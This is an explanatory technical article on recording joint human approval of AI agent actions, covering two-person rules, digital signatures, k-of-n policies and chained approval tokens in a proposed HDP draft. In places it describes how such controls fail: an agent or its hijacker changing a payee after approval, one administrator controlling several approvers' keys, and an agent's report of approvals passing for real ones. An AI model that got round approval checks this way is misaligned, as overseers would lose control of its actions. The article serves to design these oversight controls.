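# Joint approval of an AI agent's action by several people: chained records, independent approvals and threshold signatures

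## Two-person approval and the signatures that record it

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software. It can place an order, change a file or send money. An organisation may want two or more people to agree to some of these actions before the agent takes them. An action has joint approval when the required number of different eligible people, called approvers, have each approved it.

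Months after a payment that required joint approval, an auditor may want to know who approved it and whether they approved that payment or a different one. Digital signatures help because the auditor can check a signed record without trusting the agent or the database that stored it. The approvers can sign the record in several ways, which do not all prove the same thing.

### Where two people have to agree

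Security specialists use the terms two-person rule, two-person control and dual authorization for a requirement that two people approve an action. *Dual Authorization for Physical Access*, an entry in the Secure Controls Framework's catalogue of security measures, describes a safe or high-security cage that opens only for two authorised people, each with a separate card, key or PIN, so a thief can't open it with one stolen card.

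For computer systems, the usual reference is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It catalogues safeguards for US federal information systems, though it covers national security systems only if the responsible officials approve. Dual authorization is entry AC-3(2), and myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* reproduces the current wording. The entry requires an organisation to enforce dual authorization for certain privileged commands or other actions, and leaves a blank for the organisation to list them. Each organisation therefore decides for itself whether a large payment, for example, needs two people.

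NIST intends the rule to reduce insider threat by preventing one employee with the right access and bad intentions from acting alone. Two employees can still conspire, so NIST suggests that organisations consider rotating the duty to make this harder. Under an older wording, which Tenable's *AC-3(2)* still carries, organisations did not require dual authorization when public or environmental safety called for an immediate response. Under the current wording, they consider the risk of using the mechanism in such cases, so whether to allow an emergency bypass is now a matter of judgement.

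NIST also uses dual authorization in other controls, with small but important differences. AC-3(2) refers to two *authorized* individuals. For changes to a system's components, myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization* refers to two *qualified* individuals, who have enough skill to judge whether the proposed change correctly implements the one the organisation approved, and who are both accountable for it. A rule can require approvers to have permission, the skill to judge what they approve, or both. Under Tenable's *AU-9(5) Dual Authorization*, an organisation can also require two people to approve moving or deleting audit information. This is sensible because a dishonest insider may want to get rid of the record of who approved what.

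Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act contains a two-person rule made specifically for AI, but it covers only remote biometric identification. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* quotes the Act's definition of a remote biometric identification system as one that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with stored data. The rule therefore doesn't cover systems that people actively engage with. The European Commission gives the example of a camera at a stadium entrance that checks faces against a blacklist. Visitors have to step in front of it to get in, so it does not count as remote.

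If a system counts as remote, the organisation using it may not act on an identification until at least two natural persons have separately verified and confirmed it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. "Natural persons" means human beings, so a second AI system cannot supply the second confirmation. The two people confirm that a face matches a name, but Article 14(5) does not require them both to approve what the organisation then does, so the rule is similar to joint approval of an action but not the same.

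*Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, shows that the legislators were concerned about the serious consequences an incorrect match can have for the person matched, but also wanted to avoid unnecessary burden and delay. The two people may come from the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system. It can be enough for the system to record their separate verifications automatically in its logs. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires those logs to identify the people who did the verifying.

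The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force is therefore exempt only where such a law exists. Still, police and border authorities are obvious users of remote identification, so the exception could remove much of the rule's practical effect.

The rule also does not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 14 without changing its wording. The National Law Review reports that the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include remote biometric identification, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Most high-risk systems already on the market before the new date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards.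 Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

None of these provisions requires an ordinary company to get two approvals for a purchase that an AI agent has prepared. A company that wants this rule writes it into its own policy.

### Keys, digests and signatures

Automatic logs are sufficient under Recital 73, and they are fine for many purposes. But a log entry such as "Ben approved, 14:02" is only as reliable as the program that wrote it and everyone who has had write access since. A digital signature makes the record less dependent on them.

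The signer starts with a key pair, two numbers that a program generates together. The holder keeps the secret key and gives the public key to anyone who may need to check a signature. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the secret key from the public one, if the scheme is sound. Two operations then suffice:

- Sign(secret key, message) produces a signature.
- Verify(public key, message, signature) returns "valid" or "invalid".

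The message stays readable because signing does not encrypt it. If somebody alters a single character after signing, verification fails. Somebody without the secret key cannot, in practice, produce a signature that verifies for a new message. Ed25519 is one widely used signature scheme. *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026), an individual draft that the Internet Engineering Task Force has not endorsed, requires Ed25519 for signed records of what people have authorised AI agents to do.

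A digest is a short fingerprint of data, computed by a cryptographic hash function. The input can be any length, but the digest has a fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. Changing one comma in a sixty-page contract changes the digest completely. Different inputs with the same digest must exist, because there are more possible inputs than the 2^256 possible outputs, but nobody knows how to find such a pair for SHA-256. Anyone can compute a digest, because it requires no key, so on its own it is no evidence of who approved anything. It lets a short signed record identify the exact version of a long document or of another record.

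Signatures and digests both work on bytes, and this causes more trouble than one would think. Consider two descriptions of a payment in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```
{"payee": "S-4471", "amount": 400000}
{"amount":4e5,"payee":"S-4471"}
```

The two lines contain the same payee and amount, but their bytes differ in field order, spacing and number format. They therefore have different digests, and a signature on one fails when an auditor checks it against the other. The mismatch arose because one program saved the record in its own style, not because anyone cheated.

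Canonical serialization is the remedy. All parties agree on one fixed byte form for any given content, and convert the record to that form before they sign or check it. In the scheme that Dalugoda adopts, RFC 8785, both lines above become:

```
{"amount":400000,"payee":"S-4471"}
```

The signer builds the record without its signature field, converts it to canonical form, signs the resulting bytes and attaches the signature. The verifier removes the signature, repeats the conversion and checks the signature against the resulting bytes.

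The conversion must handle duplicate field names and very long numbers carefully. Suppose a record contains the field "amount" twice, once with 400 and once with 400000. Some programs keep the first value and others keep the last, so an approver's screen might show a payment of $400 while the payment system prepares one of $400,000. Dalugoda therefore requires software to reject duplicate field names before any of them are discarded when the record is read. RFC 8785 also relies on a number format that represents every whole number exactly only up to about nine quadrillion (2^53), so two different 17-digit account numbers can round to the same value. Storing account numbers as text is safer.

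Canonical form standardizes only how a record is encoded as bytes. If one record names the payee as "Acme Ltd" and another as "Acme Limited", their digests differ, even if a person would easily see that both names mean the same firm.

A valid signature shows that someone or something applied the secret key belonging to a particular public key to exactly these bytes. To conclude that Ben approved the payment, an auditor also needs grounds to believe that the public key belongs to Ben, that nobody else could use the secret key, and that Ben knew what he was signing. Ben may not even hold the secret key. In HDP, an issuer, which can be a company's server, signs the record on behalf of the approver (whom Dalugoda calls the "principal"). Dalugoda claims only that a valid record establishes what the issuer recorded.

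The date on a record has the same limitation. A signature protects the date from later tampering, but the signer may have written the wrong date, either by lying or because their clock was wrong. An auditor who has lost the public key, or who has no reason to trust the copy at hand, can only report the record as unverified. If a thief has had the secret key, any signatures the thief made with it will also pass verification.

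### A payment of $400,000

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent for purchasing. The agent finds an invoice, matches it with an order and prepares a $400,000 payment to a supplier. Company policy requires any two of Alice, Ben and Chitra to approve a payment of this size.

This is a 2-of-3 rule, one case of a k-of-n rule, under which any k of n named people must approve. Three pairs can satisfy it: Alice and Ben, Alice and Chitra, or Ben and Chitra. If Chitra is on holiday, the other two can still get the supplier paid, whereas a rule that required two specific people would block the payment if either was away. If Ben is dishonest, he cannot push a payment through by himself, but two dishonest approvers can, whatever kind of signature is used. The policy specifies how many people must approve and who they are, but not how they sign, so the same policy could be used with paper signatures.

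To approve the payment, the approvers need something exact to approve. "Pay the supplier" will not do. The agent's software can write out a description such as this one, already in canonical form:

```
{"amount":400000,"currency":"USD","one_time_number":"7f3a91","payee":"S-4471"}
```

The digest of that description is the action digest. If the agent, or somebody who has gained control of it, changes the payee after Alice has looked, the action digest changes too. The description includes a one-time number because companies often pay the same supplier the same amount more than once. Without it, next month's payment of $400,000 would have the same description and digest as this month's, so the approval for the old payment would also be valid for the new one.

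The company's payment service sits between the agent and the bank and acts as the enforcement point, the component that lets the payment through or stops it. The auditor comes in much later, with the stored records and, ideally, trustworthy copies of the public keys.

Suppose Alice and Ben approve. Dalugoda specifies one way of recording this, describes another as an alternative, and leaves a third to a possible future version of HDP:

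- In chaining, the record of Alice's approval comes first, and Ben's signed record carries a parent link, a field that names hers.
- In independent composition, Alice and Ben have separate signed approvals, and a common action digest or a receipt (an authenticated statement by an application that certain approvals belong to a certain task) binds them to the payment.
- With a threshold signature, Alice, Ben and Chitra each hold a share of a key, and any two of them can together produce one signature under one public key.

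## What makes several approvals one joint approval

The payment service may hold two valid signatures, one for Alice's approval and one for Ben's, and the payment may still lack joint approval. Five conditions have to hold, and any of them can fail while every signature verifies:

- The approvals concern the same action.
- They come from different people, and each person counts once.
- Each of those people was eligible to approve this action.
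- Each approval was in force when the action ran.
- The people who approved are, together, enough to satisfy the rule.

### How each condition can fail

Suppose Alice approves the $400,000 payment to supplier S-4471. The agent then rereads the invoice, decides that the money should go to S-4417, and asks Ben to approve the new version, which he does. Both approvals are genuine and both people are eligible, but each payment has only one approval. The two action digests differ, so a program that compares them will detect the mismatch.

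The mismatch is harder to spot when one approval is broader than the other. Alice might approve "clear this month's supplier invoices" while Ben approves just one of those payments. In a loose sense they have approved the same *task*, which is how Dalugoda describes joint approval. But Alice has not approved that payment unless company policy treats approval of a task as approval of every payment in it.

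Separation of duty, an older, related rule, applies to whole tasks by design. In *Beyond Separation of Duty*, Li and Wang describe it as requiring a team of at least k people to perform a sensitive task, without referring to the individual steps. If Alice places an order and Ben pays the invoice, two people have carried out the purchase, but only Ben has approved the payment.

The second condition fails if Alice approves on her laptop, forgets, and approves again on her phone, which holds a different key. The payment service then has two valid signatures from one approver. It therefore has to count people, which requires a reliable list of whose key is whose.

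One person can also control approvals given under two names. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a security company's preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines which parties can actually cause an action, regardless of the policy. It treats everything under the same administration, key ownership or recovery process as one "trust domain". If an IT administrator can reset both Alice's key and Ben's, the administrator can produce both approvals and send the money alone, even though the policy requires two people. An auditor can check from a staff list that Alice and Ben are different people, but has to study how the company manages its keys to find out whether anyone else controls both keys.

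For the third condition, suppose Ben and Dev, who works in marketing, approve the same payment. They are different people, but Dev's approval doesn't count because the policy doesn't name him. Li and Wang point out that separation-of-duty policies state how many people must take part but not what qualifications they need. A rule requiring "at least two employees" would count Dev's approval. Eligibility can also change over time. If Chitra left the list of approvers on 1 March and approved a payment on 3 March, the auditor needs the list as it stood on 3 March. Eligibility can depend on the action too, since a company may bar Alice from approving a purchase she requested.

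The fourth condition fails if Ben approves on Monday and withdraws on Tuesday because the supplier's bank details look odd, but the agent pays on Wednesday. Ben's signature from Monday still verifies. The company also has to decide which moment counts as the payment running. Wu and colleagues distinguish an approved request from the command that follows it, the attempt to execute it and the resulting change in the world. For example, a bank can refuse a payment that everyone has approved. A sensible choice is the moment when the company's payment service lets the payment through, because the service can't stop it after that.

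Finally, suppose the policy requires all three approvers for the first payment to any new supplier, and S-4471 is new. Alice's and Ben's approvals meet the first four conditions, but the payment still needs the third person's approval.

There is little evidence that existing systems reliably prevent these mistakes, though most of them look easy to prevent. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviews research on AI assistants whose work involves people other than their user, including whether an approval is valid for the person it supposedly comes from. It found no demonstration that controls on authorisation and provenance reliably stop an invalid authorisation from leading to a consequential action. In some of the cases it covers, an invalid authorisation still reached an action that the controls were supposed to govern.

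### Which groups of people are enough

"Any two of three" is short for a list of groups. Three people can form eight groups, counting the empty one, and under the company's rule four of them are sufficient:

- {Alice, Ben}
- {Alice, Chitra}
- {Ben, Chitra}
- {Alice, Ben, Chitra}

The three pairs are minimal, meaning that neither member is enough alone. A k-of-n rule has n!/(k!(n−k)!) minimal groups, which gives 3 for a 2-of-3 rule and 10 for a 3-of-5 rule. Any group that contains a minimal one is also enough.

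If F stands for the family of sufficient sets, a for the action and t for the moment when it runs, the five conditions fit into two lines:

```
S(a, t) = the set of eligible people whose approval of a is in force at t
a has joint approval at t  if and only if  S(a, t) is a member of F
```

A set contains each member only once, so Alice's signatures from her laptop and phone give S = {Alice}, which is not in F. Dev is never in S, and Ben is no longer in S once he withdraws his approval.

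A family of sets can also express rules that a count can't. *Quantifying Trust* (2026), on managing the financial risk of AI agents, has a release rule with three possible signers: the human who requested a job, that human's AI assistant, and an underwriter. The assistant must sign, along with either of the other two. The minimal sets are {assistant, underwriter} and {assistant, human}, while {underwriter, human} is insufficient even though it also contains two signers. Each signature covers the job's identifier and a hash of the agreement, which satisfies the same-action condition. The rule does not require joint approval by several people, however, because the assistant is software and {assistant, human} contains only one person.

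Some rules also depend on who objected. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) describes a voting rule with two thresholds, k for approvals and r for rejections, and gives some evaluators a veto. An action is rejected if anyone with a veto rejects it or if at least r evaluators do. Otherwise, it is approved if at least k evaluators approve it and escalated, possibly to human review, if fewer do. Suppose k and r are both 2, Alice and Ben approve a payment, and Chitra rejects it. The payment stops if Chitra has a veto. Otherwise, it goes ahead, because one rejection is below the threshold. Alice and Ben are the approvers in both cases, so an auditor who has only the approvals can't tell whether the payment satisfied the rule. A company that allows vetoes therefore has to keep the rejections too.

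### All-of, any-of and what happens by default

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a framework for enforcing constraints on AI agents while they run, offers two ways to combine people's authority in workflows that serve several people. Under *all-of*, every relevant person's authority must be present and unrevoked, so each has a veto. Besanson's example is a purchase that needs the requester's authorisation, a manager's approval and the finance department's release of the budget. Under *any-of*, one qualified person's authority is enough, as when any senior clinician can authorise an exception in an emergency.

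For Alice, Ben and Chitra, all-of has one sufficient set, which contains all three people. Any-of has seven, because every set except the empty one is sufficient. The 2-of-3 rule falls between these, and Besanson's algorithm has no separate option for it. One could build the 2-of-3 rule by requiring all-of within each pair and any-of across the three pairs.

Besanson requires the system's designer to declare which rule applies to each class of action, and calls a silent default to any-of unsafe. Software with that default would carry out an action as soon as one relevant person had authority, even if the others lacked it. SARC therefore defaults to all-of, and a designer who wants any-of has to declare it and specify who qualifies.

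This seems right for payments, because the company finds a forgotten setting much sooner when the default is all-of. If somebody forgets the setting and the default is any-of, Alice alone can send $400,000, and perhaps nobody notices because the payment goes through. If the default is all-of, the payment waits until Chitra returns from holiday, and the supplier complains. All-of is a worse default where delay itself is dangerous, as in the clinical emergency, so such exceptions need to be declared in advance.

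SARC's rules combine authority, though, not approvals. Ben has authority to approve payments even on days when he hasn't looked at any. Besanson also writes all-of with the mathematical symbol for intersection. Neither Alice nor Ben may make a $400,000 payment alone, so a literal intersection of what each may do alone would exclude it, even though a two-person rule exists to let them make it together. All-of fits joint approval only if "authority" means each person's right to contribute an approval.

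### Approving and reporting an approval

*A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) handles this better. It develops a logic for deciding whether a computer system should grant a request. In this logic, a principal is anyone or anything that can make a statement, including a user, a machine or a cryptographic key, which is a broader meaning than in HDP. The paper notes that a system may trust A and B together on some statement while trusting neither alone, which is the company's situation.

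Two of their definitions matter here. With s standing for "make this exact payment", they are:

```
(A and B) says s       if and only if   A says s, and B says s
(B quoting A) says s   if and only if   B says that A says s
```

Suppose Ben signs a message that reads "Alice is happy with the $400,000 payment to S-4471". The company's rule needs two statements, "Alice says s" and "Ben says s". Ben's message supplies neither, even though his signature is valid and the payment is the right one. Ben may be lying, may have misheard Alice, or may be thinking of last month's invoice, so his message doesn't count as her approval. It isn't his own approval either, since he can report Alice's opinion while disagreeing with it. If he adds "and so am I", the message contains his approval but still only a report of hers.

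The same reasoning applies when an AI agent tells the payment service "Alice and Ben have both approved". The agent is quoting two people, and its message contains no approvals, even if the agent signs it.

A system may still act on reports. In the simplest scheme that Abadi and colleagues describe, a server receives a signed message from B saying that A wants something. The message is evidence that B said so, but not that A gave B any authority. The server grants the request if "B quoting A" is on its access control list, the list of principals it trusts for that request. A company could add "Ben quoting Alice" to its list, but Ben could then get a payment through alone.

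In a stronger scheme, Alice signs a certificate that makes Ben her delegate, and he can then speak "for" her. This doesn't make Ben two approvers either. In the algorithm that Abadi and colleagues propose, an entry such as "Alice and Ben" requires a match for each name. Ben's own request matches "Ben". His request on Alice's behalf comes from "Ben for Alice", which the algorithm treats as a different principal from Alice, so her name stays unmatched and the server refuses.

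One person can't count as two by approving twice, because in the calculus "A and A" equals A. But if an entry names a group, one person may be able to satisfy it without a second approver. Suppose the list has an entry "Alice and Finance", meant to require Alice plus a colleague from the finance department. If Alice belongs to Finance, she can speak for the group, so she satisfies both halves of the entry alone. "A manager and a member of Finance" has the same weakness whenever a manager works in Finance.

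The company wants to require approval from "any two *different* people from this group", but the basic calculus can't express that without listing every combination. A 2-of-3 rule takes three entries, but a 3-of-10 rule takes 120. Abadi and colleagues sketch an extension in which an entry contains variables x and y and requires them to differ, and say that the idea deserves further study. Their logic also leaves out timestamps and lifetimes, so it can't determine whether Monday's approval was still in force on Wednesday.

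### Whether the approvers must know about each other

Suppose Alice checks the amount against the order and approves, but only because she expects Ben to check the supplier. Ben is travelling, so Chitra approves instead, having looked only at the budget. All five conditions hold even though nobody has checked the supplier.

One could argue that this isn't joint approval. Companies often require a second approver to catch mistakes, but approvers who don't know who else is approving, or what the others are looking at, can leave something that none of them checks. Alice's approval rested on an unrecorded assumption about who the second approver would be, and she might have refused if she had known it would be Chitra.

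Abadi and colleagues explicitly leave this condition out. When A and B both make a request, they need not make it "in concert". There is also a practical argument for leaving the condition out. If Ben can see that Alice has already approved, he may rely on her judgement and check less carefully, which he can't do if he doesn't know about her approval. The EU's rule for remote biometric identification likewise requires separate checks. Besides, Alice did know about Ben, but that didn't help because she was wrong about what would happen next.

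Nobody can tell from a signature on the action digest what Alice believed, so a definition that depended on her beliefs would be very hard to audit. It seems better to leave mutual knowledge out of the definition and add the missing check to the policy. If only Ben is competent to check suppliers, the company can require his approval, which removes {Alice, Chitra} from the sufficient sets and leaves the other three. Alternatively, Alice can sign a conditional statement, "I approve if Ben has checked the supplier", and the payment service can hold the payment until Ben signs a statement that he has done so.

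### Delegation, replacement and late approval

Several other arrangements also produce a series of signed records with more than one name in them.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) uses "composite principal" to mean a chain of delegation, though the term sounds like a group of approvers. A human delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to an executing agent, and so on. No member of the chain can pass on a capability it doesn't have. The last agent may use only the unexpired capabilities that every member of the chain has.

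For example, Alice might have the right to make payments of up to $50,000. She gives the purchasing agent the right to pay approved suppliers up to $30,000, and that agent gives a payment agent only the right to pay supplier S-4471 up to $20,000. The chain has three members, but Alice is the only human, and she may never have seen the invoice.

Adding Ben to the delegation chain doesn't create a joint approval. Suppose Alice delegates to Ben, who delegates to the agent. In Tallam's design each delegator signs their own step, so the record has signatures from two of the company's approvers. But Alice has signed a statement about what Ben may do, and Ben has signed one about what the agent may do. Neither has necessarily approved a particular payment. A longer chain can also never permit the $400,000 payment, because delegation only narrows authority, even though Alice and Ben can approve it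 together under the 2-of-3 rule. Dalugoda makes a similar distinction in HDP, where joint approval is not delegation by several principals and does not combine their authority.

Supersession means replacing an earlier record with a later one. If the supplier corrects its invoice to $380,000 and Alice approves the new amount, there are two signed records, and the second refers to the first. But both come from Alice, and they concern different payments. In HDP, an issuer may also start a new record because a high-risk action requires fresh confirmation from the same approver. Alice has then approved the same payment twice, and S is still {Alice}.

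An auditor can't tell from the approvers' names alone whether an HDP record supersedes an earlier one or adds a joint approval, and HDP uses the same parent link for both. A superseding record keeps the old record's approver unless the issuer overrides that field, so a record naming Ben can replace one naming Alice.

Approval after the fact comes too late to count as part of a joint approval. Suppose the agent pays at 14:00 with only Alice's approval, and Ben signs at 16:00. At 14:00 the set S contained only Alice, and by 16:00 Ben could no longer stop the payment by refusing to sign. His signature can still be useful, because it shows that he accepts the payment and perhaps shares responsibility for it. A company that allows emergency payments may well require such a review.

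## Chaining: the second approver signs a reference to the first

In HDP, the parent link in Ben's signed record is the identifier of Alice's record, and Ben's signature covers it.

### Who proposed HDP, and its standing

Asiri Dalugoda works at Helixar Limited, a company in Auckland, New Zealand. The first version of his draft, which listed the company as the author, appeared on 25 March 2026. A second version followed on 3 August. The fourth and latest is dated 6 October and is called -03 because the numbering starts at 00. The record format has stayed at HDP 0.1, and most changes concern how people should check and use the records.

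All four versions are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. A draft lapses after at most six months unless the author replaces it, and the October version expires on 9 April 2027. When that version was published, Helixar's own TypeScript software still followed the previous one.

On the mailing list of a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) group that discusses digital credentials, Wyman (2026) objected that Dalugoda had turned down suggestions for making HDP more general because they fell outside the scope of his company's commercial platform. Wyman argued that standards bodies exist to develop general mechanisms that don't favour anyone's commercial product. Dalugoda later added a passage on using the same mechanism for other kinds of record, and credits Wyman with helping to shape it. HDP is best read as one company's proposal, which several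 people have reviewed but no standards body has adopted.

### What an HDP token contains

HDP calls each signed record a token. In other systems a token is often something like a pass, which entitles its holder to do something. An HDP token entitles nobody to anything, and the October version forbids services from using one to decide whether to allow an action. It is a JSON object with six fields:

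- `hdp` is the version of the format.
- `header` contains the token's identifier, the times of issue and expiry, a session identifier and, optionally, a parent link.
- `principal` identifies the approver.
- `scope` records what the approver asked for.
- `chain` lists the steps that AI agents declare they have taken.
- `signature` contains the issuer's signature, the name of the signature scheme and usually a label for the key.

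The `token_id` is a UUID, a random-looking 128-bit number meant to be unique to each token. The `session_id` is a string that the issuer and the agent's software agree on before the issuer creates the token. An auditor can use the `session_id` to gather the records for one piece of work.

A token can name only one principal, so two approvers need two tokens. Each token must include the principal's identifier and the identifier's type, such as an email address or an internal code. The approver's name is optional. Dalugoda recommends internal codes if the token will travel to agents outside the company, because the company can then keep the table that links codes to names private.

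The main part of the scope is `intent`, the approver's request in ordinary language, ideally in the approver's own words. The scope must also state how sensitive the data is, whether the agent may make outbound network requests and whether it may store anything permanently. It has no separate field for a payee, an amount or an action digest, so Alice's `intent` has to contain the payee and amount, for example "Pay USD 400,000 to supplier S-4471, one-time number 7f3a91". It would help to include the action digest too, since a program can compare two digests more reliably than two sentences.

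The `chain` field records hops, which are handoffs from one agent to another, and is unrelated to the chaining of approvals. If the purchasing agent passes the payment to a second agent, the issuer adds a signed entry for that hop to `chain`. The chain of approvals consists of several tokens, each with its own `chain` of hops.

The issuer makes the root signature while `chain` is still empty. It covers the version, header, principal and scope. An auditor has to empty `chain` again before checking it. Agents can therefore add hops for weeks without affecting the root signature on Alice's approval. Each hop has its own signature, which covers the root signature and all earlier hops.

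Software may remove the principal before forwarding a token to an agent that doesn't need to know who approved the task. But the root signature covers the principal, so nobody can verify the shortened token. The company has to keep a complete copy for the auditor.

### Recording Alice's and Ben's approvals

For the $400,000 payment, the procedure goes as follows:

1. The agent prepares the payment, and the issuer and the agent's software agree on a session identifier.
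2. Alice approves. Her issuer creates token T1, with Alice as principal and the payment in the scope, and signs it.
3. Ben approves. His issuer creates token T2, with Ben as principal and its own description of the payment in the scope.
4. Before signing T2, the issuer copies T1's `token_id` into T2's `parent_token_id` field. It then signs T2.

The two headers could look like this, with the identifiers shortened and the times and version left out:

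```
T1, Alice's approval
{
  "token_id": "a11c...",
  "session_id": "sess-7f3a91"
}

T2, Ben's approval
{
  "token_id": "be40...",
  "session_id": "sess-7f3a91",
  "parent_token_id": "a11c..."
}
```

The link must be in the header before the issuer signs T2, because the root signature covers the header. If somebody adds a link after signing, or replaces "a11c..." with another identifier, the signature no longer verifies. The two tokens can have different issuers with different keys. For example, if Ben works for a partner company, that company's server can issue T2.

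At the beginning of the project, in March, *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) already described linking T2 to T1 as a way to record joint approval without a threshold signature. The wording in March and August was that "Human A issues" T1. The more careful October wording, that Human A's approval "is recorded in" T1, allows for an issuer other than the approver.

### The four checks

In the October version, Dalugoda requires an auditor who examines a joint approval to do four things:

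1. Verify the integrity of each token against its issuer's public key.
2. Verify that each token after the first has a parent link equal to the `token_id` of the token before it.
3. Verify that all the tokens have the same `session_id`.
4. Obtain trusted information from the application that identifies each link as a joint approval.

To establish integrity in the first check, the auditor verifies the root signature, the version number, the numbering and order of the hops, every hop's signature, and that the token doesn't exceed any limit on its number of hops.

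In the August version, Dalugoda required every verifier to reject an expired token, and tokens expired after 24 hours by default. An auditor who examined the payment six months later would have had to reject both approvals, even if they were genuine and given in time. The October version leaves expiry out of the integrity check, so a token that verifies on the day of the payment also verifies years later with the same key.

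For the payment, the second check compares "a11c..." in T2 with "a11c..." in T1. The third compares the two session identifiers. If either pair differs, the tokens don't meet HDP's definition of a joint approval, even when the parent link is correct.

The fourth check is necessary because the same parent link can also mean supersession. The application might keep an authenticated record that T1 is the parent, T2 is the child and their relationship is joint approval. That record must be tied to each token's issuer key and root signature. If the auditor can't obtain the record, the correct finding is "unknown relationship", even if the signatures, link and session all pass.

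The August version had only the first three checks, but Dalugoda told applications to work out a link's meaning from context, typically by looking at whether the parent token was still valid and had not been superseded. In the October version, he forbids inferring the meaning from expiry dates alone. This is an improvement because a company can replace an approval long before it expires.

### Order, waiting and missing tokens

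In normal use, T2 contains T1's identifier, but T1 can't contain T2's because T2 doesn't exist yet when the issuer signs T1. An auditor who has only Ben's token can therefore see that an earlier token existed and look for it, but one who has only Alice's token can't tell whether anyone else approved. For this reason, the company has to keep every token from a session, as Dalugoda recommends for records linked by supersession.

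Ben also has to wait at least until Alice's issuer has started her token, because his issuer needs that token's identifier for the parent link. He can still read the invoice while she reads it. HDP doesn't require Alice to go first. If she is on a flight, Ben's approval can become T1 and hers T2. Under the 2-of-3 rule there are three possible pairs and two orders for each, so six different two-token chains can record a sufficient approval.

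Alice's approval can expire before Ben gives his, and the two tokens can still pass all four checks. If each approval lasts 24 hours, and Alice approves at 09:00 on Monday and Ben at 10:00 on Tuesday, hers has expired an hour before he approves. The integrity check ignores expiry, and HDP's separate report on the authorisation period covers agents' late hops but not approvers' tokens. If the company wants both approvals to be in force when the payment runs, its own software has to compare the times.

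The order of the links also doesn't prove the order of signing, because software can generate a UUID in advance. A server that issues both tokens could reserve "a11c..." for Alice, sign Ben's token with that parent link on Monday, and sign Alice's on Tuesday. The four checks don't compare the issue times, and an issuer could enter false times anyway. This hardly matters for an ordinary payment, because the 2-of-3 rule doesn't depend on who approved first. It matters if the policy requires, say, a manager to approve only after the finance department has.

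### Three approvers and forks

If a new supplier requires approval from all three people, Chitra is the third approver, and her token T3 has T2 as its parent. In general, a chain of n approvals needs n tokens and n − 1 links.

```
A line:   T1 <- T2 <- T3

A fork:   T1 <- T2
          T1 <- T3
```

Under a 2-of-3 rule, chaining approvals in a line means that an extra approval can make the record more fragile. Suppose all three people approve in the order Alice, Ben, Chitra, and the company later loses the public key of Ben's issuer. The auditor can still verify Alice's token (T1) and Chitra's (T3), which are enough to satisfy the policy. But T3 refers to T2, not T1, so the only link between the two verifiable approvals is a token the auditor can't verify.

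A fork arises when Ben and Chitra open the request at about the same time. Both see that Alice has approved, and T1 becomes the parent of both their tokens. The second of HDP's checks can't accept all three as one chain. In the order T1, T2, T3, it fails at T3, whose parent should be T2. In the order T1, T3, T2, it fails at T2, whose parent should be T3.

The auditor can still accept T1 and T2 as one chain, or T1 and T3 as another. Either chain satisfies the 2-of-3 rule, so the fork does no harm in that case. If the policy requires all three people, neither chain is enough. Everyone has approved the payment, but the fork leaves only two approvals in each chain.

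HDP has a similar problem with hops, because two agents can extend the same token at the same time. For deployments that need a single line of hops, Dalugoda requires the issuer to track the latest accepted state and reject any extension based on an older one. He doesn't give this rule for approvals, but a company could apply it to them. If Ben's token arrives first, the software rejects Chitra's and asks her for a new one with T2 as its parent. Her existing token can't be reused because its signature covers the parent link. The software could also let only one person approve at a time, which avoids forks but makes the wait longer.

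### Covering the earlier signature or only its name

The parent link in T2 is the identifier of Alice's token. Ben's signature covers that identifier, but not Alice's signature or the payment description in her token. If an issuer had signed two different tokens with the identifier "a11c...", the link would match both.

HDP handles hops more strictly, since each hop's signature covers the root signature itself and the signatures on all earlier hops. Dalugoda also recommends fetching a stored token by its digest if somebody else controls the store, because a different, validly signed token could be stored under the same UUID. The parent link still uses the UUID, which stays the same as agents add hops to T1, whereas a digest of the whole token would change every time. But T1's root signature doesn't change either, so the link could have used a digest of that signature. The trusted record in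 HDP's fourth check refers to the root signatures, which partly makes up for the weakness, but only if the company keeps that record.

Two established ways of signing in order cover the earlier signature itself. The W3C's Data Integrity specification, a standard for attaching signatures to structured data, calls a signature together with its details a proof. Several people can attach proofs to the same document. If the order matters, a later proof can include a `previousProof` field with the identifier of an earlier one, and the result is a proof chain. For the payment, the proofs could look like this in shortened form:

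```
[
  {"id": "proof-A", "proofValue": "(Alice's signature)"},
  {"id": "proof-B", "previousProof": "proof-A",
   "proofValue": "(Ben's signature)"}
]
```

This looks just like HDP's parent link, but the signing procedure is different. The software includes Alice's complete proof, with her signature, in the data that Ben signs. His signature therefore covers the payment description, the name "proof-A" and Alice's signature. If somebody swaps her proof for another one with the same name, Ben's signature no longer verifies. His proof also counts as verified only if hers does.

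Proof chains have two further advantages for joint approval. All the proofs are attached to one document, so Alice and Ben can't end up with different payees in their records, as they can with two HDP tokens. `previousProof` can also contain a list, so if Ben and Chitra both name Alice's proof, a later signer can name both of theirs, joining the two branches. Ben still has to wait for Alice, and the wait is stricter than in HDP because his software needs her finished signature, not just an identifier reserved for it.

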